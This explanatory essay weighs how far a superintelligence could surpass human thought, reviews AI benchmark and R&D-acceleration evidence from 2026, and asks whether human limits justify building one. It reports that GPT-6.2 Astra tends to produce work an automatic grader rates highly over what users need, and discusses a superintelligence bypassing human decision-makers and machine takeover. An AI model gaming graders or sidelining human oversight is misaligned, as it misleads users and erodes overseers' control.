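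### A year of thought in 53 minutes

Suppose that a machine thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the machine needs

525,600 ÷ 10,000 = 52.56 minutes

to do a year's thinking, or about 53 minutes.

The factor of 10,000 comes from *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They start from the fact that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Taking a billion as the round figure, a transistor can switch ten million times for each spike, the brief pulse that a neuron sends when it fires. They then suppose that a machine needs 1,000 switches, one after another, to do the work of one spike:

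(10⁹ ÷ 10²) ÷ 10³ = 10⁴

Yudkowsky and Soares consider 1,000 sequential switches a very generous allowance, because the brain does most of its work in parallel. But the allowance covers only the information in the spike itself, and the machine would also have to compute whether the neuron fires. Nobody has established how many transistors that takes, though Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if it needed many more than 1,000 switches in sequence. They also assume that the circuits are built for the purpose and that people have already worked out which computation to run. They use the figure to illustrate what physics allows, not to forecast what any particular machine will do.

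The result depends heavily on the number of switches in sequence.

| Switches in sequence per spike | Speed compared with a person | Time for a year of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 times | 53 minutes |
| 100,000 | 100 times | 3.7 days |
| 10 million | the same | 1 year |

Existing systems are far slower than the speed in the first row. A language model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 75 words a second, because a token averages about three quarters of an English word. Someone giving a talk at 160 words a minute says 2.7 words a second, so the model is about 28 times as fast. The comparison is rough because nobody knows how many written words correspond to one human thought.

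Even a very fast mind has to wait for slower things. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the overall gain when only part of a job speeds up:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/n)

Here f is the share of the job that becomes faster and n is how many times faster it becomes. Sotala applies the law to programs that run on many processors at once, but the arithmetic is the same for research. If thinking takes up 90% of a project and waiting for experiments the other 10%, a mind that thinks 10,000 times as fast still needs just over a tenth of the original time. The mind might use its spare time to choose better experiments, a possibility the formula leaves out. Sotala notes that people often use extra computing power to solve a larger problem in more detail instead of solving the same one sooner.

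### Why more bits don't mean better reasoning

The model that writes 100 tokens a second is also well above the human rate of about ten bits per second. A token averages about four characters, so at one bit per character its throughput is

100 tokens/s × 4 characters/token × 1 bit/character = 400 bits/s.

That is forty times the human figure, and it would be the same if everything the model wrote were wrong.

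Speed can make up for weak reasoning when there is a reliable way to check the answers. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and a program can recognize a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of 1,000 attempts fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Attempts by the same model usually share mistakes, so the real odds are worse. Without the program, about ten of the 1,000 answers would still be right, but the model would have no way to pick them out.

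The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes this kind of imbalance in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the newest models in late November 2026. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he says it has very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. It also seems very good at producing work that an automatic grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user needs. He bases this on his own impressions and those of other users, but more systematic tests have found a similar weakness in judgment.

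### How much room is there above human thought?

The physical differences between human and ape brains are fairly small, yet only humans have launched rockets. Bostrom argues that the much larger changes possible in machines would probably have even greater effects, and that people may be unable to grasp the result intuitively. If he's right, a superintelligence might have thoughts that no person could have, much as no chimpanzee could follow an algebraic proof.

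The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that any mind can. A machine with more speed and memory would get there sooner, but people can also extend their own speed and memory with tools. The forum post *Are Human Brains Universal?* makes a similar case by analogy with computers. A device with a small, fixed memory can't check whether the brackets match in arbitrarily long formulas, because it eventually loses count. With the right set of basic operations and unlimited paper, it could carry out any computation that any other computer can, so no further upgrade would let it compute anything new. On this argument, humans have reached that level and chimpanzees haven't, and no higher level exists.

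The post compares whole civilizations and allows humanity the lifetime of the universe to solve a problem. With that much time, a person with a pencil could do a language model's arithmetic. A model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each token it writes. At one operation every ten seconds, without sleep, the person would need about 63,000 years to produce the first token, and might still not understand why it was the right one.

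*Are Human Brains Universal?* accepts most of this. It grants that a superintelligence could quickly solve problems that would take human scientists centuries, and might handle abstractions too large for a human brain. It also admits that it has no rigorous definition of "universal". The remaining disagreement with Bostrom is about whether the machine's thoughts would be different in kind. This matters less than it seems to, because a universal reasoner that worked thousands of times as fast as people might still meet the standard definition of superintelligence.

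Other arguments are about limits that the world itself places on any mind. Heninger and Johnson (2023) base theirs on chaos in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. If errors double every day, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more accurately extends a forecast by only ten days, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. Measuring them a million times more accurately extends it by only 20. The best weather simulations become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days, and quantum effects prevent anyone from ever measuring the starting conditions perfectly.

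Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behavior unpredictable. That would make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate and brains much harder to emulate, since a simplified model of each neuron might not be good enough. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much this chaos affects what people do. They also expect that a superintelligence could predict the statistics of chaotic systems better than people can. And many goals don't require long forecasts. A pilot who can't predict turbulence a minute ahead can still land the plane by correcting for each bump as it comes.

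A lack of data is a more general obstacle. The forum post *Limits to Learning* points out that AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, took days to surpass what people had learned over centuries. Self-play gave it virtually unlimited data. Most data about the world can't be generated this way, so a mind that wants to do something new has to try, fail and learn, as rocket engineers did. The post compares the value of intelligence and knowledge by asking readers whether they would rather have an IQ of 200 or all the research papers of the next fifty years.

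The papers are clearly very valuable, and however intelligent a machine is, it can't work out the result of a chemistry experiment that existing knowledge leaves open. But some minds can learn more than others from the same data, and *Limits to Learning* itself notes that larger neural networks do. Copies of a machine could also collect data faster than any person by running many experiments at once and pooling the results. In mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers, machines are already much closer to AlphaGo Zero's position.

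Computational hardness also limits all minds. If the only way to open a lock with n switches is to try every setting, each extra switch doubles the work. A machine a million times faster than its predecessor could manage only 20 more switches in the same time. Most computer scientists believe that many practical problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, get harder in a similar way as they grow, although nobody has proved it. But people rarely need the perfect route, and Sotala points out that specialized programs can be efficient on particular cases of problems that are intractable in general.

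These limits affect some fields much more than others. Chaos prevents even the cleverest forecaster from reliably predicting the weather on a given day next year, but it places no such limit on mathematics. None of these limits shows that human ability is near the maximum in every field.

### Where AI systems stood in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, produces the best-known measure of their progress. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing the same ones. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* explains that METR then fits a curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon.

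| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

A time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works on it. A model might finish a twelve-hour task in a few minutes.

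The first five figures come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Lee warns that the Opus 4.6 figure is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks the model can't do, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest in the collection. In May 2026 METR called all its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

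Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, after adding much longer tasks. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from this update, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, and isn't strictly comparable with the older figures because the tasks have changed. Faisal also gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase every year.

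METR's update also tested judgment, and the models did badly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new ways to evaluate AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that companies train the models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check each one. It's much harder to reward a model for choosing a good research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

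The same gap appears in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, succeed at the company's own research tasks. In October 2026 the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. So the agents succeed about half the time on tasks of a few hours, while METR's new figure is about forty hours. If METR's figure also refers to a 50% success rate, the gap is roughly tenfold or more.

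The technology writer Ramez Naam uses a stricter standard, requiring the AI to succeed 80% of the time. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for vague or impossible requests. Projections based on METR's older chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR had expected some difference, because it times generally skilled programmers and a specialist may do the same task up to ten times faster. Witkin adds that METR's tasks rarely involve other agents, scarce resources or costly mistakes, which make real work harder. OpenAI's success rates still showed progress, roughly doubling or better in seven months, but "a week of human work" describes performance on tidy tasks.

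Mathematics is the clearest case of machines passing most human experts on checkable problems. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch had meanwhile corrected the problems and cut their number from 50 to 43, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections are far too small to explain the rise. Epoch has declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

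ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to everyday learning. It puts the player in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context, the text it can draw on at any moment. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models.

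The same model produced both scores, so the difference came from the software around it, whose context tools help the model keep track of what it has seen. The lower score shows a clear gap between Astra and people. The higher one suggests that better tools could close that gap, at least on this test, though the foundation doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

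The most detailed evidence on whether an intelligence explosion might be starting comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

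This estimate was higher than Anthropic's own earlier ones. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card (the safety document released with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times in a card for a Haiku model. METR's estimate included three unreleased models that are better than any available to the public. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

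A faster pace doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. It thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted. Outsiders can't check this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of it. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies speed up.

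Naam offers other explanations. Anthropic started behind its rivals, so part of its rise came from catching up. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis doesn't establish how much AI itself contributed.

OpenAI's progress shows a much smaller change. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on OpenAI's figures, puts the company's progress since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index. Epoch's estimate for leading models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The comparison is rough because the periods overlap and the versions of the index differ, but it suggests a rise of about 17%. If heavy use of AI were enough to double any company's pace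 of research, OpenAI's figure should be higher.

Individual workers report much larger gains. Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice their estimate for an earlier model a few months before. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Even if the employees are right, Amdahl's law can reconcile their figure with METR's. A twelvefold gain on about 55% of the work, with no gain on the rest, would double the overall pace.

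A single doubling of the pace wouldn't lead to an explosion if it then leveled off. METR found that AI's contribution was increasing over time and saw no significant bottlenecks ahead, although Anthropic also redacted the bottleneck analysis. Zvi says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation relies on about one year of data from one company, and on an index that mostly measures well-specified tasks.

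A smaller experiment by METR tested whether AI could make research progress without human help. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement takes people about $2,500 worth of work. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved improvements of only about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI-generated ideas were usable in principle, but many weren't very original. Newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, may do better.

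People still supply most of the important ideas at the leading companies. McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. OpenAI researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to iXBT. Some who work on the first stage of training said they had developed solutions with the company's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another said he was still the better judge of which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

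## Are human limits a reason to build superintelligence?

The limits of human thought give people a reason to want more problem-solving ability. Whether they also give people a reason to build a superintelligence depends on what else could supply that ability, and how safely. Supporters seldom set the argument out in full, but it needs something like these four premises:

1. Humanity faces grave problems that it hasn't solved.
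2. The limits of human thought are a main cause of this.
3. A superintelligence would remove that cause.
4. No safer remedy would do as well.

Even if all four premises are true, they don't quite prove that people should build superintelligence, because it could turn out worse than the problems it was meant to solve. Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, since people still die of cancer and dementia, and several countries could start a nuclear war. The other three are much less certain.

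### Where the argument comes from

The most extreme version of this argument is Good's claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He doesn't explain in the abstract of his 1960s paper what people need saving from. The likely reason for the claim, according to an account on the technology site Gizmodo, is that Good thought problems such as the arms race, pollution and war needed better thinking than people could manage. Retellings of the paper almost always leave the claim out, according to the same account.

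Good later changed his mind about the conclusion. In autobiographical notes from 1998, quoted in James Barrat's 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He now thought international competition would keep people from stopping a takeover by machines. He could have changed his mind about the remedy without giving up anything he had said about the limits of human thought.

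A few years before Good's paper, the engineer Douglas Engelbart had much the same worry but proposed a different remedy. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) wrote that the complexity of humanity's problems was growing even faster than its population and output. People face these problems with limited senses and limited means of acting, and can take only small mental steps. Yet he thought a person's intellectual effectiveness had "little likelihood of being intelligence limited". Someone with a good brain but no experience of modern life can't drive through traffic or request a library book. Engelbart attributed the difference to four things that culture supplies: artifacts, language, methods and training. Together, these let people break a large problem into steps small enough for a human mind. He saw no reason why improving them shouldn't bring gains comparable to those in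 travel since horses and sailboats.

As a teenager in the 1990s, Eliezer Yudkowsky had no patience for gradual improvement. In *Sites*, a short announcement of new web pages, Yudkowsky (1996) gave the "Interim Meaning Of Life" as getting to the Singularity as fast as possible. His reasoning appears in a passage from one of those pages, *Staring into the Singularity*, which a reader copied into Toph's Notes. He argued that no problem is hard in itself and that there are "only problems that are hard to a certain level of intelligence". He thought a tiny increase in intelligence would make some impossible problems obvious, and a substantial increase would make all of them obvious.

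That may be roughly right for a puzzle that contains all the information needed to solve it, but it can't be right for every problem. No amount of intelligence makes the side effects of an untried drug obvious if they depend on facts about the body that nobody has measured.

Demis Hassabis based a business plan on a similar idea. When he pitched his AI company DeepMind to investors in 2010, step one was to solve intelligence and step two was to use it to solve everything else, as he recalled in a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) wrote up. An article on the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) website lists cancer, climate change, energy, genomics and macroeconomics among the subjects he expected AGI to master. It also ties this hope to human limits, because an AGI would not be limited by the size of a skull or a body's energy supply.

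The plan assumes that these problems share a bottleneck. If cancer researchers mainly lack experimental data, and governments mainly lack agreement about who should pay to cut emissions, solving intelligence would help with one problem much more than the other.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Economists have tested something close to the second premise by measuring how much progress researchers produce. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, started from a simple identity:

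growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

They divided the growth rate by the effective number of researchers for several industries, products and firms. They calculated the effective number by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so money a laboratory spends on a microscope instead of a scientist still counts as research effort.

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Chipmakers kept up this pace for decades, but by the end they needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher was contributing less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. For the United States economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimated that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41,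 or about 5% a year. To keep growth constant, the country would have to double its research effort every 13 years.

These figures measure percentage growth, which makes the decline look steeper than it would in absolute terms. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, so doubling that number meant fitting in 2,300 more, while doubling a chip with a billion transistors means fitting in another billion. Each doubling had become a much bigger job, even though researchers hadn't become worse at adding transistors.

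The study also doesn't show that the human brain is to blame. One rival explanation, called "fishing out," is that researchers find the easy ideas first and leave the hard ones. If so, the difficulty lies in the ideas that remain, and a superintelligence would face it too.

Benjamin Jones puts more of the blame on human learning. *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (Jones, 2008) begins with the fact that people are born knowing almost nothing and absorb information at a limited rate. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Inventors can respond by studying for longer, which leaves less time for inventing, or by learning a narrower field, which makes them more dependent on colleagues. Ted Hoff, for example, had the original idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn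 the design into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin.

To test this, Jones used records of American patents up to 1999, which list the inventors' names from 1975 onwards. Patents don't give dates of birth, so he ran names and zip codes through a public-records website and found a unique match for 56,281 of 224,152 inventors. Three things had changed over time:

- The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period, with an upward trend in all 36 technological fields.
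- The age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade among people who first appeared in the records between the ages of 25 and 35.
- Inventors who worked alone became steadily less likely to switch fields from one patent to the next.

Jones also compared fields, estimating how much knowledge lay behind a patent by counting the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Fields with more underlying knowledge had larger teams and more specialized inventors, but their inventors didn't start any later. Jones's explanation is that few people would choose a field that demanded five more years of study than another and paid no better, so people in fields with more to learn study a smaller part instead of studying for longer.

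Some of these trends could have other causes. Employers may ask for more degrees than the work needs, and cheaper communication makes large teams easier to run, though it wouldn't by itself explain why teams are larger where there is more to know. Jones also acknowledges that the inventors whose ages he found aren't a random sample, although controlling for observable differences changed little. His account also fits the low measured rates of human information throughput.

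The third premise depends heavily on whether Jones or the fishing-out theory is closer to the truth. A machine would escape most of the burden of knowledge, because a company can copy whatever a trained model has learned. Growth statistics can't be used to tell the two theories apart, because Jones shows that in his model the burden slows growth in much the same way as fishing out does. He allows that both may be happening.

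Even if fishing out is the whole story, extra researchers would still help, only less than one might hope. For the American economy, Bloom and colleagues estimated that each 1% rise in productivity makes the next rise about 3% harder to achieve. If that relationship continued to hold, a permanent k-fold increase in research effort would eventually raise the level of productivity by a factor of

k^(1/3).

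A thousand times the effort would make the economy ten times as productive, which would be an enormous gain but would not come close to solving everything else.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, they used four decades of data on American firms to separate two steps that Bloom and colleagues had treated as one: getting from research to ideas, and from ideas to growth. They found that firms now obtain more patents, on average, for a given amount of research, and that the link between a firm's patenting and its productivity growth has stayed fairly steady. The decline has been in the part of firms' growth that patents don't account for.

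Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because a firm can split one invention into five patents, and lawyers may have become better at getting patents through. But if the average patent had come to represent less invention, the link between patents and productivity should have weakened, and Fort and colleagues found no such weakening. Their result is in tension with studies from 1984 and 1993, cited by Jones, that found the number of patents per researcher or per research dollar falling. The direction of the trend may depend on the period and on which firms a study covers.

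If Fort and colleagues are right, the case for building artificial researchers gets weaker. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, explains why. If growth is limited by how little each researcher produces, as Bloom and colleagues argue, then the economy needs a great many more brilliant researchers. If something else limits growth, it isn't clear how much they would help. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests one possibility, that ideas have become harder to sell.

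Another, simpler reason to doubt that human limits alone explain the slowdown is that human brains have hardly changed since the Industrial Revolution, while growth sped up and then, about fifty years ago, slowed down. The forum post *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* treats growth as a balance between ideas getting harder to find and people getting better at finding them. Growth has accelerated over the long run, so people have generally improved faster than ideas have become harder to find. A fixed limit on the brain can contribute to a slowdown only if something else grows, such as the amount a beginner has to learn.

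Some problems also last long after somebody has thought of the answer. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Clever ideas helped in between, including a freeze-dried vaccine that survived in hot climates and a strategy of vaccinating each patient's contacts. But for most of those 184 years, a working vaccine existed and a great many people didn't get it. So the second premise looks true of some research, especially in fields where beginners have a lot to learn, but much weaker as an account of grave problems in general.

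### What a superintelligence would still have to wait for

Economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker if the amount of land stays the same. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed asking the same question about intelligence in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. His list of the things that limit the returns to intelligence has five items:

- The outside world runs at its own speed. Cells take time to divide, and an experiment on mice can't go faster than the mice.
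- The data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that a far better mind could predict them only a little further ahead.
- People impose constraints. They pass laws, require clinical trials and resist changing their habits.
- Physical laws are absolute, so no one can send a signal faster than light.

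Covid-19 vaccines show how the first and fourth of these can dominate. In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorized it in December, after the company had tested it on tens of thousands of volunteers. An infinitely fast thinker could have saved those two days, and perhaps some more time by planning better trials. But the quick design relied on decades of research into messenger RNA, and better thinking might have shortened some of that research.

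Amodei thinks these obstacles matter most at first, and that an intelligent system finds ways around many of them over time. It might invent an instrument that collects the missing data, or replace a slow experiment on animals with a faster one on cultured cells. Only the physical laws are fixed. This is why he expects AI to speed up medicine greatly, but not to make progress instantaneous.

Amodei's best evidence is discoveries that depended mainly on someone noticing them. Biologists had known since the 1980s about a peculiar stretch of bacterial DNA, later found to be part of the bacteria's immune system. About 25 years passed before anyone realized that this system, CRISPR, could become a general tool for editing genes. More people thinking about it, or better ones, might have realized this much sooner. It's hard to know how typical this is, since a list of famous breakthroughs leaves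 out projects where the thinking was excellent but the results still took ten years. Amodei also has a financial interest in the argument, because he runs a company that sells AI. But his framework is useful even if you reject his forecasts, because it divides a vague dispute about the power of intelligence into separate questions about particular fields.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put far more weight on people and institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products, which goes only as fast as people and organizations can change. Their example is electricity. Factory owners gained little from just replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned the buildings around many small motors and retrained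 the workers, which took about forty years.

Slow adoption can also be sensible. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that it missed about two thirds of cases. Hospitals that waited for such a check served their patients better, but a rule that forces everyone to wait will sometimes delay a product that works.

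Unlike an electric motor, a superintelligence could do much of the reorganizing itself. It could redesign the factory, write the training course and draft the application to the regulator. But it couldn't finish quickly if every decision were left to people who need months to make up their minds. The more often it bypassed them, the less say they would have over what it did. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to transform the world within a few years therefore assumes either that institutions will move much faster than they ever have or that people will give up a good deal of control.

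The third premise therefore holds for the shortage of thought itself. A superintelligence would end that shortage by definition. How much that would help depends on the problem. A proof in pure mathematics needs very little besides thinking. But a treatment for dementia also needs patients willing to try it and years to see whether they decline, and a peace treaty also needs governments that want peace.

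### Could better tools and larger groups do as well?

Engelbart illustrated his proposal for better tools with an architect working at a screen about three feet wide, with a computer he called a "clerk". The clerk shows the building from any angle, looks up parts in catalogs and works out that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart also recommended making the quickest gains first, starting with tools for computer programmers, and using those gains to make the next ones. This is a feedback loop much like Good's, except that a person takes part in every round.

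Architects now work much like this. Yet Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell during the decades when such tools spread. The tools may well have prevented a steeper fall, but by those figures they didn't keep up with the growing difficulty of research. Anyone who wants to rely on them has to explain why the next generation of tools would do better.

Adding researchers has been the main way to keep growth going, but the supply of people is limited. Suppose 1% of a country's workers are researchers, the workforce stays the same size, and the number of researchers has to double every 13 years. After about 86 years, every worker would be a researcher. The world as a whole has more room to add researchers than this example suggests, because billions of people have never had the chance to do research. Educating them would be worthwhile for other reasons too.

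Larger groups are also harder to run. A team of five contains 10 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, while a team of fifty contains 1,225. Team size also seems to change the kind of work that teams do. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They reported in *Nature* in 2019 that large teams tended to develop existing ideas, while small teams more often introduced new ideas that displaced earlier ones. The study can't show that splitting up a large team would make it more original, because people may form small teams when they have an unusual idea. But it does suggest that a research community can't replace a few very original thinkers just by getting bigger.

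### How far can narrow AI go?

In the fields where it works, narrow AI, which is built for one kind of task, offers much of what people hope for from superintelligence. The best example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. An average protein could in principle fold in about 10³⁰⁰ ways, so nobody could find the right one by checking them all. AlphaFold learned from known structures which shapes are plausible, and it can predict a protein's shape within seconds. Hassabis says in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) that his team used it to predict the structures of all 200 million proteins known to science in a year.

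AlphaFold does this without any goals in the wider world, and nobody worries that it will take over. It also depended on about 150,000 known protein structures, which biologists had spent thirty to forty years determining with expensive equipment. Hassabis calls this "just about enough data". If biologists had started twenty years later, the same program might have failed.

He looks for three things when deciding whether a problem suits present AI techniques. Solving it should amount to searching an enormous space of combinations. It should have enough data to learn what that space looks like, or a simulator that can generate more. And it should have a clear objective, such as winning a game or minimizing the energy of a molecule. Materials, weather forecasting and parts of fusion research meet these conditions fairly well. Macroeconomics, which was on his earlier list for AGI, meets them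 poorly, because economists have little data on rare events such as depressions and people disagree about what the economy is for.

Hassabis also thinks asking the right question is the hardest part of science, and he doesn't believe AI systems can do it yet. For about the next decade, he expects people to supply the hypotheses while AI tools make their work perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficient. If he's right, people could get a large part of the benefit while still deciding what to work on. A tenfold gain would equal more than three doublings of research effort, or about forty years of doublings on the figures from Bloom and colleagues.

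Relying on narrow AI has two problems. First, a narrow system can be dangerous if misused, since a program that designs medicines can also design poisons. Second, although narrow AI is a good way to meet humanity's needs, companies may not stop there. The most capable models of late 2026 are already general, and a company that has one usually finds it easier to apply it to a new field than to build a specialized program.

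### Could people be made more intelligent?

Another remedy would be to raise human intelligence itself. Brain implants look unpromising because the flow of information into and out of the brain doesn't seem to limit healthy people. So most of the serious proposals involve genes.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made the best-known estimates in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). Couples who use in vitro fertilization often have several embryos to choose from. If doctors could predict each embryo's later IQ from its genes, the couple could pick the highest. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the predictions for one couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. One way to arrive at this number starts from the standard deviation of IQ in the population, 15 points, which makes the variance 225. If simple genetic effects account for half of that, and half of those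 effects vary among the children of the same parents, then

√(225 × ½ × ½) = 7.5.

The expected gain is this figure multiplied by how far the best of n random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations.

| Embryos to choose from | Best draw above average | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 |

Choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of 10 only about doubles the gain, and most couples don't get even ten usable embryos. Shulman and Bostrom therefore considered a much more powerful method, in which scientists turn cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm, make new embryos from these and choose again. Five rounds of picking the best of ten might add up to 65 points. Biologists have bred mice from eggs made out of stem cells, but the human version is still experimental, and nobody knows whether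 the arithmetic holds for scores so far above the normal range.

Later work has made the simple version look weaker. The table assumes that doctors can predict the genetic part of IQ almost perfectly. In 2019, Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues recalculated the benefit using the genetic scores then available, and found that choosing the best of ten embryos would gain only about 2.5 points. They also found that in 28 large families with grown children, the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of the families. Genetic scores for intelligence also get part of their accuracy from differences between families, such as parents' wealth, which don't help anyone choose between siblings.

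A small rise in an average can greatly increase the number of people at the top. If every child gained 11.5 points and the spread stayed the same, about nine times as many people would have an IQ above 145. With a gain of 2.5 points, the number wouldn't double. Only a few percent of babies in the United States come from in vitro fertilization, so the real effect would be much smaller in either case unless far more couples used it.

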